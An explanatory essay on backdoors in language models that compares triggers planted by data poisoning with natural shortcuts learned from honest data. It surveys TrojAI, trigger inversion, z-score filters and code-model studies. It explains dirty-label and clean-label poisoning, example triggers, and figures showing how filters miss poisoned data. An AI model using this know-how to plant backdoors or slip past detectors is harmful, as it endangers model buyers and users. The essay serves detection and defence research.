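# Telling planted backdoors from natural shortcuts in language models, and why the meaning of a trigger matters

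## Planted backdoors, natural shortcuts and natural Trojans

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden link between some feature of the input, usually a word or phrase, and a behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. Most research concerns backdoors that an attacker planted. But models can also learn similar links by accident from data that no one has tampered with, and someone who finds a link by probing a finished model has no simple way to tell whether it was planted.

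An attacker could tamper with the training data of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so that it labels any review containing the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" positive, however scathing the rest is. This classifier is hypothetical, but the phrase is a real trigger, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, took from a language model that their programme had poisoned. A classifier can also learn to rely on a particular word without any tampering. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a real classifier trained on a public set of film reviews. The name Spielberg appeared mostly alongside praise in those reviews, so the classifier learned to count the name as evidence of a positive review.

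Both models label ordinary reviews about as well as expected, and both lean towards "positive" when a particular string appears. The outputs alone don't show whether someone planted this tendency or it arose by accident.

### How an attacker plants a trigger

The phrase in the first classifier is a *trigger*, an input feature whose presence switches a model to a particular behaviour, called the *target behaviour*. In that classifier, the target behaviour is giving a wrong label. In one of the chatbots that Reese and colleagues describe, it was giving a correct answer that turned into an advertisement for a fictional product.

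Attackers in the research literature mostly use *data poisoning*, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) summarizes the method. The attacker starts with N clean training examples, each a text with its label, chooses a trigger, and inserts it into M of the texts, where M is much smaller than N. The ratio M/N is the poisoning rate. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also overwrites the labels of those M examples, so a damning review containing the trigger phrase is labeled "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. For instance, the attacker might add the phrase only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is still correct.

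Ordinary training then installs the backdoor. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, write the training objective as the sum of the model's error on the clean examples and its error on the poisoned ones, where the attacker's label counts as correct. Training reduces the whole sum, and the easiest way to do that is to classify normal text properly and give the attacker's label when the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of what happens inside the network, based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words of a text against each other. In some attention heads of a poisoned model, the trigger words draw attention away from the rest of the sentence, and the output flips.

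Researchers describe the result with two numbers. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which an attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the tester counted. If half the reviews in a test set are already positive, a "trigger" that does nothing will have an ASR of about 50% for the target label "positive". Counting only the negative reviews removes this inflation.

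### What honest data can do

The second classifier's habit comes from a *spurious correlation*, meaning that a word and a label occur together in the data although the word is no reason for the label. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label. They asked human annotators to judge this, then trained a program to imitate those judgments using pairs of sentences in which different words appear in nearly the same context. The data contain "it's refreshing to see a movie that" in a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" in a negative one, so "refreshing" seems to affect the label. For a sentence that ends "under the direction of spielberg", the closest match ends "under the direction of kevin", and both are positive, so the famous name made no difference.

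A model that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a *shortcut*. A *natural shortcut* is one learned from data nobody tampered with. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives "performances" as another neutral word that a sentiment classifier may associate with praise. In Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, the name of the actor Steven Seagal weighed more heavily towards "negative" than the word "failure" did.

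Standard accuracy tests tend to miss such shortcuts because test reviews usually come from the same source as training reviews and carry the same correlation. The shortcut therefore doesn't lower the score and may even raise it. It causes errors in the minority of cases where the correlation doesn't hold, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film, and detecting them requires scoring those cases separately.

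A shortcut is still far from something an attacker could use. Wang and Culotta's classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, and they studied the film-review words whose weights had an absolute value of at least 1.0. A word with a weight of exactly 1.0 multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.7 each time it occurs. Adding it once to a review that the model rates 10% likely to be positive raises that probability to 23%, so the label stays negative. Adding it three times raises the probability to 69%, which changes the label to positive.

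A natural shortcut strong enough to be used in this way is called a *natural Trojan* or natural backdoor. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for them in 14 normally trained text classifiers downloaded from a popular public repository. Their method, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to find an input pattern that forces a chosen output. Each of the 14 had a trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%. In one sentiment classifier, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of test reviews, and the example in the paper goes from positive to negative. In another example, the words "compelling refreshing refreshing" changed the classification of a review from negative to positive.

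That last trigger doesn't fit the idea of a spurious correlation well, because Wang and Culotta use "refreshing" as an example of a genuine one. Both "refreshing" and "compelling" are fair signs of praise. The model gives such words too much weight, so three of them at the front of a review outweigh a text that any reader would call negative. A natural Trojan can therefore arise from a sound association as well as from a spurious one.

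### What TrojAI meant by a Trojan

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, did the most of any programme to draw attention to natural Trojans. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme aimed to find out whether a buyer could detect a hidden backdoor by inspecting a model from an outside supplier, and an extension in 2022 added the task of removing one. Its test team built 19,264 models, put Trojans into roughly half, and asked research teams to identify which models had them. Reese and colleagues published the final report on 23 January 2026. Its dataset table lists 6,882 models for older language tasks such as sentiment classification and only 194 large language models, so most of the programme's work with text was on small classifiers.

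That report defines a Trojan as a backdoor that makes a network "behave in a specific way when presented with a specific trigger". Reese and colleagues concede that this definition is hard to use for detection, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category of input may contain a Trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make an already trained model fail, cause a second difficulty. A clean model can fail on them in much the way a poisoned model fails on its trigger. To keep the cases apart, the test team trained its models to high accuracy and hardened them against adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but this helped only partly. False positives, meaning models without a planted backdoor that a detector flags as having one, remained a major problem throughout, and the research teams had to write filters to discard them. Many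 turned out to be ordinary classification errors.

A tester who sees a model misbehave therefore has at least four candidates to consider.

| Candidate | Where it comes from | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Someone tampered with the training data, the training procedure or the weights | Good results on ordinary text; the target behaviour on most inputs that carry the trigger |
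| Natural shortcut | A spurious correlation in data nobody tampered with | Good results on ordinary test sets; a word or topic that pulls the output one way, sometimes hard enough to flip it |
| Adversarial input | Someone searched for it after training, using the finished model | Good results until the crafted input arrives; it may work on one text only or, in its universal form, on many |
| Plain inaccuracy | Poor training or a design flaw | Errors without any added trigger, often bunched in one category |

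Plain inaccuracy is the easiest of these to rule out, at least in principle, because the errors occur with or without the suspect phrase. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes inaccuracy and other failures outside adversarial use. It lists backdoor poisoning and evasion (attacks through crafted inputs) as separate entries, but its index has no entry for a trigger that nobody planted. An attacker who exploited one would presumably be committing evasion, although the attacker may need only a common English word.

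Natural shortcuts and adversarial inputs are much harder to separate than the table suggests. Tao and colleagues found their natural backdoors by searching clean, already trained models, and Reese and colleagues say that adversarial examples come about the same way, so the same string could go into either row. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ in kind from their nearest relative, the universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single small change that makes a model misclassify inputs of every class. Such a perturbation has no particular target label and must be too slight for people to notice, whereas a natural backdoor has a target label and may be in plain view. This argument distinguishes natural backdoors from that one technique as its inventors framed it, but it distinguishes them less well from adversarial attacks in general, since an attacker can also search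 for a visible phrase with a target label. Evidence that the training data contain the correlation behind a given string would settle which row it belongs in, but a search of the model does not supply that evidence.

### Planted by history, a trigger by function

The confusion comes from mixing up how a trigger got into the model with whether it works. Calling a trigger "planted" describes only how it got there.

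Tao and colleagues give the fullest definition by function. On their account a model f has a backdoor vulnerability if there is a transformation g, which for text usually means inserting some words, such that:

- f is accurate on ordinary inputs x;
- f assigns the target label to most of the transformed inputs g(x), with the same g throughout;
- a person would still classify g(x) as they classified x.

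Without the condition about human judgment, adding "I take all that back, the film is dreadful" to a glowing review would count as a trigger, even though the classifier would be correct to switch its label to "negative".

Tao and colleagues deliberately left training out of the list. They draw an analogy with software, where a security hole counts as one whether someone planted it or left it by mistake. For them, an injected backdoor differs from a natural one only in that an adversary tampered with the data or the training procedure.

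The clean-label attack shows how little answering one of the two questions helps answer the other. Suppose fans of a film often end their reviews with a catchphrase, and a classifier learns to treat it as praise. Now suppose the fans never wrote the catchphrase, and an attacker added it to the same reviews. The two training sets are identical, so the same training run on each yields identical weights. The first model has a natural shortcut and the second a planted backdoor, but no test of the models could tell them apart. Real cases rarely match this closely, and because backdoors and shortcuts typically arise in different ways, they can leave different traces. Those traces are evidence of where the behavior came from, to be weighed like other evidence. TrojAI had to rely on such inference because it assumed a buyer who has the finished model but can usually see little or none of the data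 behind it.

Knowing that a model was poisoned does not establish the origin of every trigger in it. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed several new triggers that also worked on poisoned classifiers, without access to the original trigger or the training data. The attacker had not chosen these triggers, but they did not come from clean data either, so neither "planted" nor "natural" fits them well. A tester who recovers a working trigger from such a model may correctly conclude that someone tampered with it without having found the attacker's trigger.

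TrojAI is inconsistent about which of the two questions its terms address. The executive summary of the final report defines AI Trojans as backdoors that someone embedded intentionally, which makes "natural Trojan" a contradiction in terms, but it uses that expression a page later. The contributors who studied natural Trojans in conventional networks write "natural vulnerabilities" instead because, they say, "Trojan" implies an intent to manipulate. The contributors who covered large language models kept "natural Trojans". They also use "adversarial attacks" as another name for planted backdoors, although the report's chapter on definitions deliberately avoids equating the two.

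### Three meanings of "natural"

The word "natural" is also confusing, because some authors apply it to triggers that an attacker planted. For Tao and colleagues, and in most of the TrojAI report, a natural trigger is one that nobody planted, so the word describes the trigger's origin.

Elsewhere, "natural" describes a trigger's style. Reese and colleagues point to an attack on a text classifier whose inventors use "natural trigger" for a passage they inserted deliberately and worded to fit the surrounding grammar and context. The inventors were contrasting it with random words dropped into a sentence, which a reader would notice. Such a trigger is still artificial in origin.

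In computer vision, "natural" can describe a trigger that is an everyday object. Wenger and colleagues found that public image collections already contain many photographs in which two objects appear together, and that an experimenter can turn these into poisoned data by changing only the labels. If the experimenter relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", a model trained on the result will learn to classify images containing a pencil as "chair". They call the pencil a natural backdoor trigger because it was already in the photographs. The backdoor is still planted, because the experimenter's false labels create the link between the pencil and "chair".

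A paper with "natural backdoor" in its title may therefore be about accidents or attacks. It is safer to use "natural" only for origin and to describe the trigger's wording separately. An *arbitrary trigger* has a meaning unrelated to the task or the target behaviour, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" when the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. A *meaningful trigger* is related to the task, the topic or the behaviour, such as Spielberg's name in film reviews. An attacker can choose either kind.

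## How ordinary training data creates triggers

A text classifier learns from texts paired with labels. These pairs don't record how a word got into a text or why someone chose the label, so training uses the same arithmetic whether an attacker planted a false link between a word and a label or the link arose by accident. In a small model, a reader can follow that arithmetic by hand.

### Why training treats both alike

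Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and converts the total into a probability p that the review is positive. Let y be 1 for a review labelled positive and 0 for one labelled negative. The model's error on a review, called its *loss*, is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. Training lowers the total loss by repeating these steps:

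1. Compute p for every review with the current weights.
2. For each word, add up y − p over all the reviews that contain it.
3. Raise the word's weight if the sum is positive and lower it if the sum is negative, in proportion to the sum.
4. Start again, and stop when the loss hardly falls any more.

Suppose an attacker's token occurs in 50 reviews, all labelled positive, and an ordinary word such as "atmosphere" occurs in 2,000 reviews, of which 1,200 are positive. All weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every review. The sum for the planted token is 50 × 0.5 = 25. The sum for "atmosphere" is 1,200 × 0.5 − 800 × 0.5 = 200, so its weight increases faster at first.

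The weight of "atmosphere" soon stops growing, however. If no other word helped with the prediction, it would stop at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, where the model predicts 60% positive. Each occurrence would then multiply the odds of "positive" by 1.5, which is too little to overturn a clearly negative review. The planted token's weight has no such limit. As long as p is below 1 on its 50 reviews, a higher weight lowers the loss, so the weight keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. The same would be true of an ordinary word that reviewers happened to use 50 times, always in praise.

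The size of the push also depends on the rest of the text. In a dirty-label attack, the token appears in reviews whose other words point to the opposite label. If those words alone give p = 0.1 and the false label is "positive", then y − p is 0.9. A word in a correctly labeled positive review that the model already rates at 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. This is one reason to expect planted triggers to end up stronger than accidental ones. But any conflict between text and label has this effect, whether or not it is deliberate. An annotator who mislabels a review by mistake can produce the same push of 0.9, while an attacker who leaves the labels correct gets only 0.1.

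Neural networks can respond to combinations of words, but they are still trained on a loss computed only from inputs and labels. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats poisoning as a special case of spurious correlation. A planted nonsense token such as "mb" becomes a strong predictor of its label, and the model learns it as it would any other shortcut. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) counts only a few studies that approach poisoning this way, and suggests that remedies for spurious correlations might work against poisoning and vice versa.

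### A test for suspicious words

If both kinds of trigger start as correlations, someone who has the training data can look for them by counting. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, supply a standard statistical test for this. For a given word and label,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word had no bearing on the label. With two balanced labels p₀ is 0.5, and with three it is 1/3. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z counts how many such deviations separate the observed share from the expected one. For p₀ = 0.5 the formula reduces to (2p̂ − 1)√n.

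The test is based on a strict view of language understanding. Gardner and colleagues call a task a *competency problem* if no single word gives any information about the label. "Amazing" can occur in sarcasm or after "not", so a competent reader would not classify a review by that word alone. On this view the link between "amazing" and praise is an artefact of how people write reviews, although Wang and Culotta would presumably class it as genuine. A high z therefore shows that a word is associated with a label, but not whether the association is genuine or how it arose.

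The planted token and the honest word from the earlier example give these values, alongside two cases that complicate the comparison:

| Word | Occurrences | Share labelled positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted token | 50 | 100% | 7.1 |
| Honest word with a mild lean | 2,000 | 60% | 8.9 |
| Honest word that happens to occur only in praise | 50 | 100% | 7.1 |
| Evenly used common word that an attacker added to 500 positive reviews | 2,500 | 60% | 10.0 |

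All four are far beyond chance. Gardner and colleagues set a conservative threshold of about z = 5, which allows a 1% risk of error across a vocabulary of 28,000 words. Significance does not separate the planted token from the ordinary word that leans slightly, which scores even higher. Strength and rarity do separate them, because the planted token is rare and always positive, while the ordinary word is common and leans only slightly. But neither measure separates the planted token from the ordinary word that occurs only in praise, because their counts are identical.

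They also fail when an attacker picks a common word as the trigger, but that choice makes the trigger weaker. The word still occurs in 1,000 genuine negative reviews, which a model would get wrong if it relied heavily on the word, so training limits the word's weight.

Gardner and colleagues explain how a word can become correlated with a label without an attacker, and why more data doesn't remove the correlation. In their model, people draw texts from an unbiased pool and discard, with probability r, any text that combines the word with the less expected label. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the share with the expected label is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if r is 0, 60% if r is one third, and 100% if r is 1. This share doesn't depend on the number of texts, so collecting more of them in the same way doesn't change it. The model describes the outcome of many biases, including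 a reviewer's habits and the wording of an annotator's instructions, though it isn't meant as a literal account of how people build datasets. An attacker who puts a token only into positive reviews produces the same counts as r = 1.

Collecting more texts by the same process leaves the share at 1/(2 − r), while z grows with the square root of n. A word that appears with one label 60% of the time exceeds the significance threshold of about 5 after some 600 occurrences. Large datasets should therefore contain more significant words than small ones. Gardner and colleagues observed this when they cut a large dataset to a random 24% of its examples and found many fewer significant words.

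### Using the test to filter poisoned data

He and colleagues used the test as a defence. They computed z for every word in a training set, flagged words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and discarded the examples that linked those words to the suspect label. They tried this on four public datasets after poisoning 20% of each in three ways: scattering nonsense tokens such as "mb" and "cf", inserting a fixed sentence, or paraphrasing the text into a rare grammatical pattern. The models were versions of BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

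On SST-2, a set of 67,349 film-review sentences, the word filter removed all the sentences with nonsense tokens and almost no clean ones. It removed all the sentences poisoned with "I watched this movie", but also discarded 24.6% of the clean sentences, presumably because genuine reviewers often use those words. On QNLI, a set of question-and-answer pairs, the inserted sentence was "no cross, no crown", and the filter discarded 0.3% of the clean examples. He and colleagues acknowledge that words beyond their cut-off can be harmless.

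How well z separates planted tokens from natural ones also depends heavily on how much of the training data is poisoned. Poisoning 20% of SST-2 would affect about 13,500 sentences. A token that occurs in a third of them, always with the same label, has a z of about 67 if the labels are roughly balanced, far higher than any word that leans only mildly toward one label. The planted token in the table occurs 50 times, which would be 0.07% of SST-2, and its z is lower than the natural word's.

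The lowest poisoning rate that He and colleagues tried was 1%, with the paraphrase attack. At that rate, the filter missed 17.1% of the poisoned sentences in SST-2 but only 0.4% in QNLI. The few poisoned examples that a filter misses can be enough for the attack to succeed. On a news dataset with the usual 20% poisoning, a combined filter for words and grammar caught about 92% of the paraphrased examples, but the rest still produced an attack success rate of 99.5%.

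In the same study, He and colleagues applied the triggers to models trained only on clean data, which had not been trained to respond to them. The nonsense tokens still had an ASR of 9.0% on SST-2 and 32.6% on a dataset of offensive posts, where the paraphrase reached 59.0%. They suspect that the paraphrasing sometimes garbles the original text, so the model is no longer classifying the same content. An ASR well above zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a link to the trigger, unless someone also measures how often a comparable change flips the output.

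### Artefacts in a public dataset

The best-documented natural triggers come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. Each example has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were so strongly associated with contradiction that models gave that label to inputs containing them, whatever the sentences meant. "Nobody" is an extreme case, with an r close to 1 in the model that Gardner and colleagues use.

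A year later, Wallace and colleagues described *universal triggers*, words that push a model towards one answer on almost any input. Some of the words they identified in SNLI also stand out in Gardner and colleagues' counts. This match connects a model's behaviour to something measurable in its training data.

The SNLI data and the way people made it suggest that these triggers are natural. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to order, and a worker who needed a contradiction could quickly produce one by writing that nobody was doing anything. If many workers shared this habit, it could explain the pattern without an attacker. Triggers with a natural origin can still be used as adversarial inputs, since anyone can add "nobody" to a sentence to force an error.

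Most of SNLI's artefacts are much weaker than "nobody". The words with the highest z are "for" and "to" for the neutral label, and "there" for entailment. These words are very common, and each is only slightly associated with its label.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn such correlations by running a model trained on SNLI on single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the figures may not carry over to full sentences. The results still suggest that ordinary training turns even slight correlations into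 slight biases, and that only the most extreme biases are strong enough to act as triggers.

### Triggers in downloaded classifiers

For SNLI, researchers could compare the trigger with the data, but the broadest survey of natural triggers, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), relied mainly on finished models. It reports 315 natural backdoors in 54 downloaded models. The paper is the published version of the 2022 preprint that found the "tomatoes" trigger, and it replaces "natural" with "inherent". The preprint's abstract gives 56 models, but both versions list 54 (40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers). Neither version specifies how many of the 315 backdoors were in text models.

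The total includes some questionable cases. One method pastes half of another image over the original, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time on one set of 20 image classifiers. Tao and colleagues find this unsurprising. Their definition requires that a person would still classify the altered image as before, which is doubtful when half the picture has been replaced.

The text results are fewer and easier to interpret. Five of the classifiers judged IMDB film reviews, five judged Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four sorted news articles by topic. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers using 40 example texts, or 80 for the news models, and then measured each trigger on the whole test set. One IMDB model had a single-word trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.8%. Four-word triggers fooled three of the Rotten Tomatoes models more than 94% of the time, and triggers of two to six words exceeded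 90% on the news models. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues report only that most of the film-review triggers exceeded 80%, which is weaker than the main text's claim about all 14 classifiers.

Tao and colleagues call the models clean because they came from trusted sources. For the text classifiers, the source was a public GitHub repository with more than 2,000 stars, but its popularity does not show that the training data was clean. Still, they found triggers in every model they examined, and an attacker is unlikely to have poisoned them all. This is strong evidence that triggers occur in normally trained models, although it does not prove the origin of any single trigger. A scanner that reports every trigger it can find will also report these, which helps explain TrojAI's trouble with false positives.

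Whether training data caused these triggers is harder to say. Tao and colleagues tested for causes only in image classifiers. They searched for triggers that worked on three classifiers at once, then applied them to other models trained on the same images. Most of the triggers still had an ASR above 70%, where random guessing would give 10%. Three further models, each trained on a random 80% of the data, also shared triggers, with ASRs from about 81% to 96%. Changes to the training settings mattered less. A smaller batch size (fewer examples per update) lowered the ASR by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked at least half the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause. But adversarial inputs also often transfer between models, so transfer alone doesn't show that a trigger reflects a real correlation in the data.

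Their search can return two quite different kinds of trigger. They ran it on a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and a vision transformer, a newer type, both trained on the same images. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class and had an ASR of 80.4% on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet. The ResNet's triggers looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. A trigger made of target-class features plausibly reflects something in the data, but a random-looking pattern that fools one type of network is hard to tell from an ordinary adversarial input.

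The text triggers were also found by searching trained models, so they could equally be called adversarial inputs. The training data might explain "tomatoes", since reviewers often mention the Rotten Tomatoes site, perhaps mostly when they disagree with its scores or dislike a film. This is a guess, but counting the word in the positive and negative training reviews would test it.

### Triggers in code models

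In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison so far between natural and planted triggers. They used language models for computer code, where a trigger is usually a variable or function name, which a programmer can change without affecting what the program does. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target output. Three smaller models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, performed four tasks: detecting security defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it. Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, only summarised code, and even these versions were small, at 1 to 1.3 billion parameters.

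For the smaller models, Chen and colleagues ran the final training stage themselves on standard public datasets and planted no backdoors. This is better evidence of clean training than downloading a model from a trusted site, although they still had to trust the datasets and the pretrained models. They used the two larger models as downloaded. They found all the triggers by a gradient-guided search over words that could legally form part of a name.

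Code search produces a ranking, so it has no ASR. The other 38 combinations gave these results:

| Task | Models | ASR of the natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting defects | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 2.8% to 73.8% |
| Summarising code | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1.0% to 22.4% |
| Summarising code | StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder | 2.6% to 10.4% |
| Repairing code | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1.2% to 9.1% |

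In 30 of the 38 combinations that Chen and colleagues report, the attack success rate (ASR) is below 10%, and in only three is it above 50%. Most of these triggers are too weak to count as natural Trojans, so the figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that natural backdoors are prevalent.

All three strong results come from defect detection, a task with two possible answers, where the models' accuracy on ordinary code was only 60.4% to 65.6%. A model that is wrong this often may change its answer easily. Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor also requires good accuracy on normal inputs.

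For comparison, Chen and colleagues used two published attacks to plant the names "rb" and "testo_init" as triggers. On defect detection, these triggers had an ASR close to 100% in all three models. The contrast with natural triggers is consistent with how models are trained, since an attacker can make the link between trigger and label perfectly consistent, while ordinary data usually contain exceptions. But a trigger's ASR doesn't reliably show whether it was planted, since the classifiers that Tao and colleagues studied had natural triggers above 90%, well within the range of planted ones.

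#### Inside the model

Chen and colleagues also measured what the triggers did inside CodeBERT, which processes text in 12 successive layers. They took 1,000 code samples and recorded how far each trigger moved the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that stands for the input at a given layer. The average distances were:

| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
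| Planted, in a poisoned model | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Natural, in a clean model | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

The planted trigger had little effect in the first seven layers and then moved the representation abruptly. In the deeper layers, inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster. The representations of inputs with a natural trigger moved gradually and stayed mixed with those of normal code. The natural trigger had a larger effect in the first layers, perhaps because the natural triggers were longer names.

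Tao and colleagues saw something similar in images. A defence called STRIP overlays a suspect image with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually stable, as it tends to when a planted trigger controls it. Against one common kind of natural trigger, STRIP worked acceptably on only 4 of 20 models. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers exploit features the model also uses for normal images, so they blend in with the overlaid images.

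This difference is a promising sign of a trigger's origin, but the code experiment doesn't separate origin from strength. The planted trigger flipped nearly every input, while the natural triggers on the same model flipped 18% and 57%, depending on the target label. The average for natural triggers therefore includes many inputs whose classification didn't change, and some of the gap at layer 12 may exist because the natural triggers were weaker. A fairer test would compare planted and natural triggers with the same attack success rate.

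#### Where the code triggers came from

To trace the natural triggers to the data, Chen and colleagues looked for words that occurred unusually often with the target output. Their measure is also called a z-score, but it differs from the one Gardner and colleagues use. They take the share of a word's occurrences that go with the target, subtract the average share over the whole vocabulary, and divide by the standard deviation of those shares. They count a word as biased if it scores above 3. This formula ignores how often the word occurs, so a rare word with a few chance co-occurrences can score as high as a common word with thousands.

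Each trigger they examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased word. The trigger that raised the ranking of code in searches for "file" was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", in which "filename" scored 6.5. Removing "filename" weakened the trigger much more than removing an unbiased word did. This is better evidence than correlation alone because it shows that the word contributes to the effect.

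Bias in the training data explains only part of the trigger's effect. The five most biased words, which Chen and colleagues tested as a trigger, had much less effect than the optimised triggers and only slightly more than random words. The search had found a combination of words that amplified a small bias in the data.

They report no such data analysis for the strongest triggers, which were in defect detection. One of these, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", made CodeBERT classify defective code as safe. In the defect-detection dataset, "Token" occurs in two samples, "Operation" in seven and "Choice" in none. The final training stage therefore can't have taught the model a correlation for "Choice". Any such correlation must come from earlier training, though the word may instead exploit a weakness in the model.

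Chen and colleagues generally reject the label "adversarial" for their triggers. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is an artificial pattern built to exploit a model's sensitivity, while their search only reveals features that the model had already learned from honest data. This argument is strongest for "filename", an ordinary name that occurs in 3.7% of the code-search samples and is biased towards the target. In one example, it lifted an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second without any other change, and a programmer could easily cause the same effect by accident. The argument is weakest for the defect-detection trigger, which Chen and colleagues themselves describe as "an adversarially crafted pattern". Most of their triggers fall between these two cases, combining a biased word from the data with other words that the search added.

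The biased words also tend to be related in meaning to the output they cause. The trigger that changed "read" to "write" in summaries contained "Write" three times, and the one that changed "open" to "close" contained both "close" and "Close". A function with "write" in its name often does write something, so the model's association is partly correct, like the link between "refreshing" and praise. We would expect a trigger learned from ordinary data to be related to its output in this way, and the later argument that an arbitrary trigger is evidence of planting depends on this expectation.

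Defences against poisoning had mixed results on natural shortcuts in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Activation Clustering looks for groups of training examples with unusual internal representations and removes them. It lowered the average ASR on UniXcoder's defect detection from 68.1% to 28.7% but raised CodeT5's from 6.4% to 11.9%. A defence that limits how strongly a model can fit its training examples raised CodeBERT's from 37.7% to 47.1%. The most reliable remedy was to retrain the model on examples that contained the discovered triggers and were designed to break their link to the target. This cut UniXcoder's ASR to 1.2%, but it works only on triggers that someone has already found.

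## How detectors report triggers that nobody planted

Someone who receives a finished model without its training data has to look for triggers in the model itself. The TrojAI teams did this in two main ways, and both can flag a model that has no planted backdoor. Trigger inversion searches for an input that forces a suspected output. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's parameters without using inputs. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

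### Searching for a trigger in text

An attacker chooses a trigger and adjusts the model's weights until the trigger works. Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger instead. For a classifier, let t be the suspected target label, D a set of sample texts that the model does not already label t, and x ⊕ z the text x with a candidate trigger z inserted. The detector looks for the z that minimises

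L(z) = (1/|D|) Σ −ln p(t | x ⊕ z), summed over the texts x in D,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the label. L is close to 0 when the trigger makes the model confident of t on every sample text.

Trying every candidate is not feasible. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and fragments of words), which gives about 28 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. Optimisation normally works by small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss, but nobody can take a small step from one word to another. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, get around this by letting each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all tokens. The weight of token j is

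w_j = exp(θ_j/T) / Σ exp(θ_v/T), summed over all tokens v,

where θ_j is an adjustable score and T is a setting called the temperature. The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a target label t and a trigger length, and start with arbitrary scores.
2. Insert the mixture into every sample text and compute L.
3. Adjust the scores slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeat.
4. Lower T in stages, so that each position concentrates on one token.
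5. Replace each mixture with its heaviest token and measure the ASR of the resulting text.
6. Repeat for the other labels, and flag the model if a short enough trigger has a high enough ASR.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of T = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. Starting at a low temperature would yield real tokens immediately, but the search tends to get stuck on tokens that barely work. So Shen and colleagues start at a high temperature and raise it again if the search settles on a poor trigger.

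PICCOLO, another text scanner that Reese and colleagues describe, uses a similar search to list likely trigger words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words. On 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, it had an AUC of around 0.9. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best inversion detectors scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in TrojAI's five text rounds of 2021 and early 2022.

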